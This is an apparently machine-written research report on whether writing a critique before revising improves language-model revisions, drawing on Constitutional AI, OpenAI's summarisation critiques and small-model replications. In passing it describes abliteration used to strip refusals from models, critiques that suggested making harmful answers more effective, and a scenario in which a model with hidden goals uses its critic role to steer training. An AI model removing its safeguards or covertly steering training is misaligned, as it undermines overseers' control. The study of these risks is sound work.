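# Does writing a critique first improve a language model's principle-guided revisions?

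## Two ways to revise a draft, and how to compare them

Critique and revision is a family of methods for improving a large language model's answers. A large language model is a program that writes text by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. The model first writes an answer, called the draft. A further prompt then contains a written rule, called a principle, such as "remove harmful content", and an instruction to rewrite the draft to follow it. A system's principles make up its constitution. Developers can show the rewrite to the user, or train a model on many rewrites so that its first answers are better.

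In many versions of the method, the model writes a critique of the draft against the principle before revising it. The critique stays in the context, the text that the model reads as it writes, so the model can use it while revising. Plenty of papers show that critique followed by revision beats the original draft, but this comparison doesn't show whether the critique helped, since revision alone might have improved the draft as much.

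### One request, revised twice

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the full procedure with a user who wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model had been trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, and its draft recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers then append a critique request, asking for specific ways in which the answer is "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The model responds that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. The researchers follow this with a revision request, asking for a rewrite free of the same seven kinds of content. The revision calls the hacking an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, advises strongly against it and mentions possible legal trouble.

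The researchers finally discard everything between the user's question and the revision. What remains looks like an ordinary question and answer, so they can run the cycle again with another principle, drawn at random from a constitution of 16. (The model sometimes lost its place and wrote a critique where a revision was due, or the reverse. Worked examples in the prompt dealt with this.)

Without the critique, the model is given the question, the VeryEasyHack answer and the revision request, and rewrites the answer immediately. The revision request still lists all seven kinds of fault, so the model lacks only the finding that this answer's problems are privacy and legality. The critiqued revision repeats both points in nearly the critique's own words, but a model that can write that critique may well be able to write the same warning without writing the critique first.

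Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) drew the same distinction in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an OpenAI paper on summarisation, where they named the two methods "conditional refinement" and "direct refinement". In this report, they are called critiqued revision and direct revision.

### The two procedures as sampling steps

Here, x is the prompt, y0 is the draft, P is the principle, c is the critique and y1 is the revision. The model writes y1 with probability p(y1 | x, y0, P) when its context contains x, y0 and P.

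- Direct revision: draw y1 from p(y1 | x, y0, P).
- Critiqued revision: draw c from p(c | x, y0, P), then draw y1 from p(y1 | x, y0, P, c).

The model that writes c is the critic and the model that writes y1 is the reviser. Often they are one model under two prompts. Both steps involve chance, so the same draft can yield many critiques and many revisions, and a comparison has to average over them. Averaged over critiques, the second procedure produces a given revision with probability

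Σ_c p(c | x, y0, P) · p(y1 | x, y0, P, c).

If that sum equalled p(y1 | x, y0, P) for every y1, the two procedures would produce the same distribution of revisions and so the same average score under any scoring method. The equality would hold if all these probabilities came from a single consistent distribution over critiques and revisions. It may not hold for a language model, because the two procedures prompt it for different texts in a different order. Any effect of the critique is the difference between the sum and the direct probability.

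### Revision gain and critique gain

S(y) is the score of an answer y. A procedure's revision gain is the average score of its revisions, S(y1), minus the average score of the drafts, S(y0). The critique gain is the average score of revisions made with a critique minus the average score of direct revisions. Because both procedures revise the same drafts, the critique gain equals the revision gain with a critique minus the revision gain without one.

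Some invented scores, out of ten, show how far apart the two quantities can be:

| Draft | Score of draft | Score of direct revision | Score of critiqued revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Critiqued revision has a revision gain of 4 points and a critique gain of zero. An experimenter who left out the third column would see scores more than double and might credit the critique. The critique gain is zero only on average, since draft B scored one point lower with the critique than without it and draft C scored one point higher.

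Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, warn about this mistake. A capable reviser may improve a draft while ignoring the critique, and a sound critique may fail because the reviser cannot carry it out. They therefore train critics with a score that also reflects whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the reviser acted on it and whether that aspect of the answer improved. For each draft they sample several critiques, have the same reviser apply each one, and reward critiques that score above the group's average. This is a good way to rank critiques against one another, but it does not measure critique gain, because the group contains no direct revision and even the best critique could be worse than none. The same caution applies to *critique utility*, the training signal in *Training Language Model to Critique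 for Better Refinement* (2025), which rates a critique by the refinements it leads to.

### What a critique could add

A self-written critique depends on the prompt, the draft, the principle, the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and chance. The reviser already has all of these except the chance, which provides no information about the right answer. Let H be whatever determines the score, such as the correct solution or a careful person's verdict. For a fixed model, the conditional mutual information I(H; c | x, y0, P) = 0, which means that once the prompt x, draft y0 and principle P are known, the critique c removes no further uncertainty about H. A human reader may learn a lot from the critique because they don't have the model's weights.

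Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the same puzzle about models that train on their own judgements. The data-processing inequality, a theorem also used in the argument above, implies that processing a model's own output can't create information that wasn't already in the model. They conclude that self-improvement, where it occurs, uses computation to extract knowledge that the model already has but that is hard to get out in a single pass. A self-written critique could help extract it in roughly three ways.

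Writing a critique first may help by giving the model more computation. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can perform before producing the next token. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T intermediate tokens raise the number of possible serial steps from that fixed depth to T. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), transformers with unbounded intermediate text can simulate any Turing machine, the textbook model of a general computer. These theorems concern what some transformer could compute, and a trained model need not use its critique that way. Direct revision also gets some of the benefit, since a 200-token rewrite is itself 200 steps. The critique's advantage is that its steps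 come before the first word of the rewrite, which could matter a lot for a long proof but little for noticing that VeryEasyHack is a bad recommendation.

A critique also commits the model to a diagnosis. If the model writes in its critique that the answer encourages something illegal, every later token depends on that statement, and a rewrite that merely softens the tone becomes less likely. A wrong diagnosis influences the revision just as strongly. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) identified feedback as the bottleneck in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of work up to May 2024. Models could refine an answer when they had reliable feedback, but struggled to produce it for their own answers.

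People often defend self-critique by arguing that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. Saunders and colleagues compare this to checking a solution, which is easier than finding one. Kamoi and colleagues found support for the argument only in tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing names that the model can verify one at a time. Even where the argument holds, it mainly supports revision, because a model that revises directly also has the draft in front of it and can recognise an error without writing it down. The case for a critique also requires that writing the error down helps.

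The remaining option is selection, in which the critic writes N critiques and a scoring step passes only the best to the reviser. In the summarisation experiment by Saunders and colleagues, critiqued revisions appeared to beat direct ones only with such selection. However, the scoring step must be accurate. *Critique-Coder* (2025) describes a related attempt in which a model trained to critique code wrote 10 solutions to each problem and 64 critiques of each solution, then kept the solution that the most critiques judged correct, but performance did not improve.

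These limits don't apply when the critique comes from another source. A different model has different weights, a failed software test shows what happened when the code ran, and a person may know the answer. Kamoi and colleagues found broad agreement that revision works when reliable outside feedback is available. Reasoning researchers call revision without such feedback "intrinsic self-correction", a term from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), which showed that several techniques lowered performance once researchers stopped telling the model which answers were right. If an experiment gives the critic outside feedback, such as a test result, it should give the direct reviser the same raw result. Otherwise, it measures the value of the test rather than the value of the critique.

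### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both procedures should start from the same drafts and use the same principle and revising model. They should also make the same number of revisions, use the same number of tokens, and give the model the same option to leave a draft unchanged.

When both procedures revise the same drafts, chance differences between first drafts don't affect the comparison. The drafts may still be poor, and Kamoi and colleagues object that the first prompt in *Constitutional AI* never asked the model to avoid harm. A weak first prompt certainly inflates the revision gain, but its effect on the critique gain is harder to predict because both procedures start from the same poor answer.

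In the wifi example, the critiqued reviser receives the list of seven faults twice, once in each request, while the direct reviser receives it once. Repetition alone might help, so a strict control would repeat the list in the direct prompt too. Both revisers should also have the same weights, sampling settings and worked examples, and make the same number of revisions, because a second rewrite may improve on the first with or without a critique.

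Of the conditions that should match when comparing the two methods, experiments most often fail to control the number of tokens. A common estimate is that a model call takes two operations per parameter for each token read or written. Suppose the prompt, draft and principle take 400 tokens, the critique 150 and the revision 200. Direct revision then processes 600 tokens. Critiqued revision processes 550 to write the critique and 750 to write the revision, for a total of 1,300, unless the system stores and reuses its computation on the shared text. Processing 1,300 tokens is enough for two direct revisions, which take 1,200, but not for also reading both to choose between them.

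In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) sample eight solutions to a mathematics problem, put each through four rounds of critique and correction, and take a majority vote. They also ran the method without the critique, so that the correcting step saw only the solution. Across two models and five benchmarks, the critique raised accuracy in nine of ten cases and tied in the other, which is evidence against the view that self-critique never helps reasoning. For the smaller model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 55.6% to 58.0%. They take this to mean that the critique does more than add tokens. But the version without a critique received no other text of similar length, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of what the critique said from the effect of the extra tokens. Some of the larger-looking gains also represent very few problems. A rise from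 0% to 6.67% on AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, is two problems.

Those tokens could also go toward a fresh attempt, as in *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method that detects when revision has stopped changing a solution and uses the compute it saves to start again.

The last condition is how the procedures handle drafts that are already fine. A model asked to identify the ways in which an answer is harmful may invent one, because the request implies that there are some. A gate, a step that determines whether a draft is revised at all, prevents this. Saunders and colleagues ran their comparison both ways, once forcing every refinement and once letting the model keep the original if it judged the original better. If only one procedure has a gate, its advantage may come from leaving good drafts alone.

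### How experiments score revisions

A preference model is trained on comparisons between answers to give any one answer a score. Bai and colleagues used one with 52 billion parameters, trained on human judgements of harmlessness, to compare their critiqued and direct revisions. It needs little enough compute to score thousands of revisions. Bai and colleagues caution that such scores become less calibrated at high values. This is a problem here because two decent revisions of the same bad draft both score high, and the gain from critique is the small difference between their scores.

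A win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers one answer to the other. A revision's win rate depends heavily on what it is compared with. Saunders and colleagues reported win rates over the original answer, which measure revision gain. Two procedures that each beat the draft nine times in ten might still differ clearly if the judge compared their revisions directly.

The judge may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model with instructions for grading. Kim and colleagues separately graded the quality of the critique, how closely the revision followed it, and the quality of the writing. Separate grades matter because a revision can follow a critique closely without being any better. To measure critique gain, the judge should see the prompt and the revision but not the critique, so that it can't reward the revision for following the critique.

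Accuracy is the simplest score where an answer key exists. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) breaks accuracy after revision into the probability that a right answer stays right (CL) and the probability that a wrong answer becomes right (CS). If a is the accuracy of the drafts, the accuracy after revision is a · CL + (1 − a) · CS. In another invented example, 60% of drafts are right. Direct revision keeps 95% of the right answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones, so it ends at 65%. Critiqued revision keeps 90% and repairs 27.5%, so it also ends at 65%. The critique gain is zero, even though the critique made the reviser better at repairing wrong answers and more likely to spoil right ones. A principle such as "remove harmful content" has no answer key, so experiments on principle-guided revision mostly have to rely on preference models and judges, whose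 errors can be as large as the gain being measured.

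## The Constitutional AI experiment: revisions with and without a critique

Bai and colleagues tested whether their method needed its critique step. Under the heading "Are Critiques Necessary?", they compare the harmlessness scores of revisions written after a critique with those of revisions written directly. The comparison takes up two paragraphs and a figure in a long paper about training a harmless assistant, and they summarise its result differently in different places.

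### How they ran the comparison

As in the wifi example, the drafts came from models that had learned from human feedback to be helpful but had not been trained to avoid harm. Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which here pushes a model towards the kind of answer people prefer.

The prompts came from red teaming, in which crowdworkers try to get a model to say something harmful. The whole project used 42,496 prompts written by people and 140,335 written by a language model from examples. The paper doesn't report how many of them were used in the comparison. In the main procedure, the model revised each draft four times, with a newly drawn principle each time. One preference model scored the revisions from models of every size, so all the scores are on the same scale.

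Skipping the critique step also removes the critique request, and several critique requests contain guidance that the matching revision requests lack. One tells the model to consider whether the user is deliberately baiting it into producing harmful content and whether the attempt worked, while the matching revision request only calls for a version with nothing harmful in it. Another lists sexism as a possible fault, which its revision request omits. Critiqued revisions could therefore owe some of their advantage to the longer instructions.

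The worked examples in the prompt raise a similar problem. Each of the five has a draft, a critique and a revision. In two of them, the critique finds nothing wrong and the revision repeats the draft word for word, which shows the model that it may leave a good answer alone. The authors don't say whether the direct reviser saw the same examples with the critiques removed. If it didn't, the two procedures also differed in how strongly the prompt encouraged the model to leave good drafts unchanged.

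### One result, stated three ways

Bai and colleagues describe the outcome in the paper's list of contributions, the section on the experiment and the caption of the score plot.

| Place in the paper | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| List of contributions | Critiques improve harmlessness | Critiques improve harmlessness |
| Section on the experiment | Critiqued revisions score better | No noticeable difference |
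| Caption | Critiqued revisions generally score higher | Similar scores, though critiques are "always slightly better" |

These statements are compatible if critiqued revisions scored higher on average at every model size, by a clear margin in small models and a margin close to zero in large ones. In that case, the list of contributions describes the overall direction of the effect, and the section on the experiment describes the size of the effect in the largest models. But anyone who reads only the list of contributions will overestimate how much critiques help the 52-billion-parameter model, which was used for most of the paper's main results.

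The abstract makes the stronger claim that written reasoning improves "human-judged performance" in both the revision stage and the later reinforcement learning stage. But for the revision stage, the paper's evidence is the preference model's scores, and it reports no comparison in which people judged critiqued revisions against direct ones.

The text gives no numbers for those scores, and it reports no statistical test. A conversion helps to show how little "slightly better" could mean. Researchers usually train a preference model so that, when two answers' scores differ by d, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 1 then corresponds to a preference of about 73%, and a gap of 0.1 to 52.5%, which is barely better than a coin toss. (Both gaps are invented for illustration.)

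If critiques had no effect, the direct revisions should sometimes have come out ahead, so the critiqued revisions "always" doing better is some evidence that the effect is real. This evidence is weaker than it looks because successive revisions build on one another. A lucky first round carries over into later rounds, so several wins in a row may amount to little more than one.

The conversion from scores to preferences is also unreliable where the scores are poorly calibrated, and Bai and colleagues warn that high scores are. A more awkward problem is that the preference model may have rewarded evasive answers, such as a flat "I can't answer that". Bai and colleagues suspect this happened with their preference models for combined helpfulness and harmlessness, because Anthropic had collected its human comparisons when it simply asked workers to choose the more harmless answer. When they later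 had people compare the finished assistants, they changed the instructions so that workers would prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

The comparison of critiqued with direct revisions didn't include this correction. The paper reports that critiqued revisions were rarely evasive, but doesn't report how often direct revisions were. If one procedure produced more flat refusals, the preference model might have scored it higher for a trait the researchers were trying to remove.

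The paper compares the two procedures only on harmlessness. For critiqued revisions, it also reports how scores changed from round to round. Harmlessness and a combined score rose steadily, but helpfulness fell. The paper has no matching helpfulness scores for direct revisions. A critique might let the model remove only the harmful part of an answer, or it might make the model so cautious that it removes too much. We can't tell which from the harmlessness scores alone.

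### Faulty critiques, better revisions

Bai and colleagues also read samples from the largest model. They found that its critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated, and that its revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. In their main example, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The draft gives practical tips, such as taking small items like candy and gum, and then goes through four rounds of critique and revision.

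| Round | Critique | Change in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer helps with a crime, and it recommends cheap items, whose theft can hurt lower-income communities | Advises strongly against theft and suggests assistance programmes and food banks |
| 2 | The answer is "perfect" | Adds a few words about the cost of groceries |
| 3 | The answer should point out that theft is illegal and discourage it more strongly | Adds that theft harms other people and the thief, and asks the user not to commit a crime |
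| 4 | Talk of illegality may be too intense for young children | Drops the statement that theft is illegal |

The first critique gets the main point right but then digresses into the social effects of stealing gum, which the revision leaves out. The critique doesn't mention food banks and assistance programmes, which are probably the most useful part of the revision. The model could evidently add help for someone who might be short of money without first writing that this help was missing.

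In the third round, the model wrongly criticizes the answer for not mentioning that theft is illegal. The previous revision had already called stealing "unethical and illegal".

The fourth critique brings up young children, although nothing in the conversation suggests that the user is a child. The model had almost certainly drawn the principle that asks whether an answer is inappropriate for young children. This time the reviser followed the critique, and the final answer no longer tells a user who wants to shoplift that shoplifting is illegal. It is hard to attribute this cut to the critique alone, because the revision request for that principle asks for an answer more "age-appropriate for children", and a model revising without a critique might have made the same cut.

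The large improvement in this example comes in the first round, where the critique seems to have added little beyond the obvious. That fits a critique gain near zero for the largest model. But the paper doesn't show a revision of the same draft made without a critique, and a single example can't establish what usually happened.

Some of the overstatement probably comes from the instructions. Four of the 16 critique requests call for the strongest argument the model can make. One calls for the strongest argument that something in the answer could be interpreted as misogynistic. If the answer has nothing to do with gender, a model that follows this instruction will exaggerate however well it recognises harm, so not every such critique is a failure of judgement.

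The worked examples may have encouraged the same behaviour. In one, the critique faults an answer about sexual consent for not warning about minors, whom the user hadn't mentioned, and the revision doesn't add the warning. In another, the critique states that arson "should be condoned", presumably a slip for "condemned", and the revision advises strongly against arson. The model therefore had at least two examples of revisions that don't follow part of the critique. A reviser that learned to do this would be partly protected from bad critiques but would also benefit less from good ones.

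### Why they kept the critiques

Bai and colleagues used revisions made with a critique for the rest of the paper. They gave two reasons that don't depend on a higher average score: a written critique may make the model's reasoning more transparent, and this reasoning may help a model uncover subtler harms or unintended consequences.

The argument from transparency holds only if the critique reflects what actually led the model to change its answer. The grocery example is mixed on this point. Someone who read only the first critique would not have predicted the advice about food banks, but the fourth makes clear why the statement about illegality disappeared. A developer who read it could decide to remove the principle about children or use it less often. Even a foolish critique can therefore help a developer find out which principle spoiled an answer.

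This benefit has practical limits. Four critiques for each of the project's 182,831 red-team prompts come to more than 730,000, so people could read only a sample. The researchers also discard the critiques before training, so any transparency the critiques provide helps developers who inspect the data but not users of the finished assistant.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong later quoted the passage about inaccurate critiques in reply to a post called *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*. The post argues that training a model on its own outputs may amplify whatever faults it started with. In the worst case it considers, a model with hidden goals would use its role as critic to influence the model being trained. The post also concedes that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. The commenter wrote that Anthropic had apparently "noticed something like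 this but didn't worry much", and described the critiques in the grocery example as somewhat confused.

The commenter has a point about the transparency argument, because an inaccurate critique attached to a good revision gives a misleading account of how the model produced it. The objection is less convincing as a case against critiques in particular. A critic's mistakes can reach the trained model only through the revisions, and a model trained on direct revisions also learns from its own unchecked writing. Dropping the critique would remove one source of error but would not solve the problem the post describes. The post favours a different remedy, in which the model writes critiques to assist a human judge, as in the work of Saunders and colleagues. Accuracy matters much more there, since a person may act on the critique.

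The experiment was poorly suited to finding subtler harms. The prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and Bai and colleagues observed that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm. That left little for a more perceptive critique to identify.

Another experiment in the same paper gives some indirect support to the argument about subtle harms. The researchers tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless answer from each of 438 pairs. They had written 217 of the pairs for this paper, mostly as subtler tests of harmlessness. Reasoning step by step before choosing significantly improved the larger models' accuracy, whereas writing a critique before revising helped the small models most. Choosing between two finished answers is a different task from rewriting one, so the result makes the argument plausible but doesn't confirm it. A proper test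 would compare revisions made with and without a critique, using drafts whose faults are hard to notice.

### No assistant trained on direct revisions

Bai and colleagues used the revisions to fine-tune, or further train, a pretrained model. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers so that the model would stay useful. They also trained a series of models on the revisions up to the first, second, third or fourth round. Because they trained all of these models on critiqued revisions, the paper can't show whether the critique step produces a better assistant than direct revision does.

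The revisions' scores alone don't settle that question. A slight advantage in the training data might disappear in the trained model. Critiques might also improve the data in a way that the preference model can't detect. When the researchers increased the number of principles, harmlessness scores didn't improve, but the revisions became more varied. The researchers valued this variety because it gives the reinforcement learning stage more behaviour to explore. Critiques might add variety too, since two critiques of the same draft can lead to different revisions. The researchers didn't quantify variety for either principles or critiques.

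### Replications on small models

Since 2025, researchers have rerun parts of the method on small open models. These should be a good place to test whether critiques help, because Bai and colleagues found the clearest advantage in their smaller models. But most of the reported gains come from comparing the complete procedure with no revision, which doesn't isolate the effect of the critique.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the method to Meta's Llama 3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang generated about 11,000 conversations with critiques and revisions and fine-tuned the model on most of them. In a second stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the less harmful of two answers to each prompt, and Zhang trained the model to favour the chosen answers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in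 conversation, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. The finished model sometimes ended its answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day.

The baseline was the same model after ordinary instruction training, with no constitutional training. The drop of 29 percentage points therefore combines the effects of the critiques, the revisions, the fine-tuning and GPT-4o's choices. Zhang traced the repetition to revisions that contained strings of emojis, and concluded that self-improvement, like reasoning, emerges only in larger models. A set of direct revisions would have shown whether the critique step introduced the emojis or the reviser would have produced them anyway.

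*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a 2026 Stanford course project by Zhang, used GPT-4o-mini to clean up the revisions before training. Zhang instructed GPT-4o-mini to remove loops, emojis and broken endings without making any answer more or less willing to help, and later used it to clean the pairs of answers for the second stage in the same way. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model favoured the preferred answer in about 68% of pairs. The project reports no new safety or helpfulness scores on held-out prompts, and it again has no direct revisions. The cleaning adds a further rewrite by an outside model, which would make any effect of the critique harder to isolate.

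*Statutory AI* (2026) used up to four rounds of critique and revision, without any training, as a baseline for its own method based on legal norms. According to both judge models, constitutional revision reduced "vulnerability", the study's measure of unsafe output, by at least 42 percentage points. This reduction is measured from the initial output, so it doesn't isolate the effect of writing a critique first.

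Of these studies, *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) is the most informative about the critiques themselves. The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 90 harmful prompts, 15 from each of six categories. Because these models had already learned to refuse such requests, the researchers first suppressed the refusals with abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activity. Each model then wrote a draft, a critique and a revision.

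The two models based on Llama improved most. One of them, a version of Llama trained to reason using outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Google's Gemma-2 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 improved much less, and their critiques often failed to identify the draft as harmful. Some critiques even suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective. The ordinary Llama model often identified the problem correctly, but then added a warning to the revision and left the dangerous content in place.

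None of this shows that the critiques helped where the models succeeded. Chacón Menke and Phan's revision prompt already includes an instruction to refuse politely and explain why if the question itself is harmful. Every question in the test was harmful, so a model could have scored perfectly by following that instruction and ignoring the critique.

For Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5, direct revision might have worked better. After abliteration, Qwen-2.5 almost always answered "no" when asked whether a described action was wrong, yet it could still classify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test. If a critique finds nothing wrong with a harmful draft, the model might not write the refusal it would otherwise have written. The comparison would be harder to interpret for the reasoning model, because it writes out its thoughts before answering and might criticise the draft there without being asked.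 Chacón Menke and Phan could have tested this by deleting the critique from the revision prompt and generating one more revision per draft, 360 in total.

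## The summarisation experiment: critiques had to be selected to beat direct revision

In June 2022, six months before *Constitutional AI*, Saunders and colleagues compared revisions written after a critique with direct revisions. Their models wrote summaries, so the revisions weren't meant to reduce harm, and people rather than a preference model judged them. The project was mainly meant to help people find faults in text written by models, and the comparison was one of several checks on whether the models' critiques were useful.

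In topic-based summarisation, a model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting or the opposing views in a news article. OpenAI's labellers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. For each passage, they usually included one question that it didn't answer, for which the correct summary is empty.

Labellers sorted the summaries' faults by coverage, accuracy and coherence, but no one wrote a principle for the summaries to satisfy, so the models had to learn the standard from examples. Applying the results to revision against a written principle is therefore an extrapolation.

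### One model trained for every step

The researchers fine-tuned each model on all the steps at once, using examples and judgements from the labellers.

| Task | What the model produces | Training examples for topic-based summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | A summary | 6,235 |
| Detecting faults | Yes or no: does this summary have a fault? | 31,279 |
| Critiquing | A description of one fault | 15,277 |
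| Judging critiques | Yes or no: is this critique valid and helpful? | 41,724 |
| Revising | A better summary | 14,323 |

Labellers who found a fault wrote a critique and then a rewrite that fixed it. For half of these rewrites, the researchers left the critique out of the training example, making it an example of direct revision. The model therefore learned both kinds of revision from the same pool of human rewrites, which is a fairer starting point than in *Constitutional AI*, where the two prompts gave different instructions.

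The two revisers still differed in their inputs and training. The direct reviser's input included a yes-or-no label for whether the summary had a fault, while the critiqued reviser's did not. The critiqued reviser was also trained only on critiques written by people, but in the experiment it received critiques from the model. Labellers found even the best model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human ones, and training on human critiques would have done little to teach the reviser to disregard bad ones.

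The researchers used five models of different ability. OpenAI had pretrained them on different data, so parameter counts would have been a poor guide to ability. The researchers instead ranked the models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts human-written text it hasn't seen. In reporting their results, they call low-loss models "large" and high-loss models "small".

### What the revisions looked like

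In one short story, the narrator describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and ends by thanking him as "Minecraft Steve". The question is where the story is set. The largest model's draft describes a medieval kingdom but doesn't mention that the story is set in a video game.

The model then critiqued its draft for not mentioning the video game, and its revision begins with "a medieval kingdom in the video game Minecraft". The critique didn't name the game, so the model must have taken the name from the passage. When the model revised directly, without a critique, it fixed the same omission by adding a sentence at the end, "The setting is in a video game." This revision is clumsier and doesn't name the game.

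Saunders and colleagues print ten such cases, each with a direct revision, a revision from a random critique and one from the best of eight critiques. In nine of them, the direct revision adds the same main point as at least one of the critique-based revisions. For a summary about a cricket tournament, the direct revision is identical to the one from the best critique.

The exception is an article about a dispute between the mayor of Washington and President Trump. The answer was supposed to give the views of opposing sides, but the draft covered only the mayor and her local critics. Both critiques pointed out, in almost the same words, that Trump's views were missing, and the revisions that followed them added his views. The direct revision only gave more detail about the mayor's side, so writing a critique first seems to have made a difference here.

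The revision from the selected critique also attributed a complaint to Trump that the draft had attributed to the local Black Lives Matter chapter. The other critiqued revision didn't make this mistake, although its critique was nearly identical, so it may have happened by chance.

The ten cases can't show how often the procedures agree. The researchers drew them at random, but only from cases where a labeller had ranked all three revisions above the draft, which excluded any case where a critique made the summary worse.

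### The comparison, step by step

Critiqued revision with selection, known as best-of-N, worked as follows:

1. The model writes a summary.
2. It writes N critiques of that summary.
3. The model judges whether each critique is helpful. Its helpfulness score is Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no)), and the critique with the highest score goes forward.
4. The model rewrites the summary with this critique in its context.
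5. The model scores the original and the rewrite for "critiqueability", the probability that a summary has a fault, computed in the same way. The rewrite replaces the original only if it scores better.

Direct revision skips steps 2 and 3. In its best-of-8 version, the model writes eight direct revisions of the same summary and keeps the one with the best critiqueability score. In a further baseline, the model writes eight summaries from scratch and keeps the best by the same score.

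Labellers then compared each result with the original summary. The gate in step 5 pulls the resulting win rates towards 50%, because a summary that the model leaves alone can't beat itself. Suppose the gate keeps the original half the time, and each such tie counts as half a win. An overall win rate of 60% then means that the rewrites that got through won 70% of their comparisons, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6. (The half is invented for illustration.)

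### Selected critiques helped, in noisy data

Revisions written after a critique appeared to beat direct revisions, but only when the model selected the critique from several. Choosing from more critiques seemed to help further. Both kinds of revision clearly improved large models' summaries but did little or nothing for small models' summaries. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that critiques helped their smaller models most.

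The researchers call these results "somewhat noisy". They plot the win rates but don't state them in the text. Their error bars extend one standard error each way, so the true value typically lies outside the bar about a third of the time.

A former colleague of the team went through the main plot line by line in *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*, a post on the Alignment Forum. The colleague puts the win rate at about 60% and thinks a single unselected critique "maybe does slightly better" than direct revision. The colleague considers the evidence suggestive but not decisive, because something other than critique quality could explain such a small effect.

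The comparison without selection comes closest to measuring how much a critique helps on its own, and it showed a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With selection, the critique procedure has both a critique and a step that discards bad intermediate text, while a single direct revision has neither, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

Length could also explain why selected critiques beat direct revision. Most of the printed revisions just add a fact to the draft, and the post calls the trade-off between length and detail unclear. A labeller who prefers fuller summaries would favour any procedure that makes them longer. If selected critiques led to additions more often, they could have won for that reason alone.

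### Eight critiques or eight rewrites

Selection costs compute, which could also pay for more direct revisions. Suppose the passage and question take 1,400 tokens, each summary 100 and each critique 25, and the system rereads everything at every call. Before the gate, the token counts would be:

- Selected critique: 8 × 1,525 to write the critiques, 8 × 1,525 to score them and 1,625 for the revision, or 26,025 in total.
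- Best-of-8 direct revision: 8 × 1,600 to write the revisions and 8 × 1,500 to score them, or 24,800 in total.

The amounts of compute are within 5% of each other because the passage accounts for most of both. If a system stored its computation on the passage, the critiques would take relatively less compute, since the model would write only 300 new tokens (eight critiques and a revision) instead of 800.

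Saunders and colleagues found that revising from a selected critique was competitive with choosing the best of eight fresh summaries, a method they treat as using roughly the same compute. Choosing among eight direct revisions "appears to be a stronger baseline" and may have outperformed revising from critiques. These results give no reason to use a fixed amount of compute on critiques.

The paper's list of contributions includes the advantage of selected critiques over direct revision but leaves out this qualification. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), also leaves it out. It states that models improve their answers more with better critiques than with worse ones or none.

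Best-of-8 direct revision has an advantage because it selects among finished summaries. The selected-critique procedure gives the model only one attempt at the rewrite, and a good critique can still lead to a bad rewrite. In a fairer comparison, the model would write eight critiques, revise once from each, and choose the best revision by the same score used for the eight direct revisions. The paper doesn't report that comparison. It would take more compute, but it would show whether critiques still help when both procedures can select their final summary.

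The same model wrote the summaries, critiques and revisions and also produced both selection scores. People, not the model, made the final judgement, but the scores were trained to predict the judgements of the same pool of labellers. A fault that these labellers tend to miss could therefore go undetected in both the selection step and the final comparison.

Such faults were evidently common. In another experiment in the paper, labellers working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the best model's summaries, and in 78% when they could see eight model-written critiques. The win rates measure which revisions people preferred, so a revision with a subtle new error could easily have won. The revision experiment also can't show how a critic with different weights or a separately trained scorer would have changed the result.

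### What happened when the model couldn't keep its draft

The researchers also ran a "forced" version without the gate, so the revision always replaced the original. In this version, small models did exceptionally badly when revising from a critique.

The small models' summaries usually had real faults to fix, so these models were mostly not spoiling summaries that were already fine. Labellers judged fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries to be faultless, compared with over 30% of the strongest models'.

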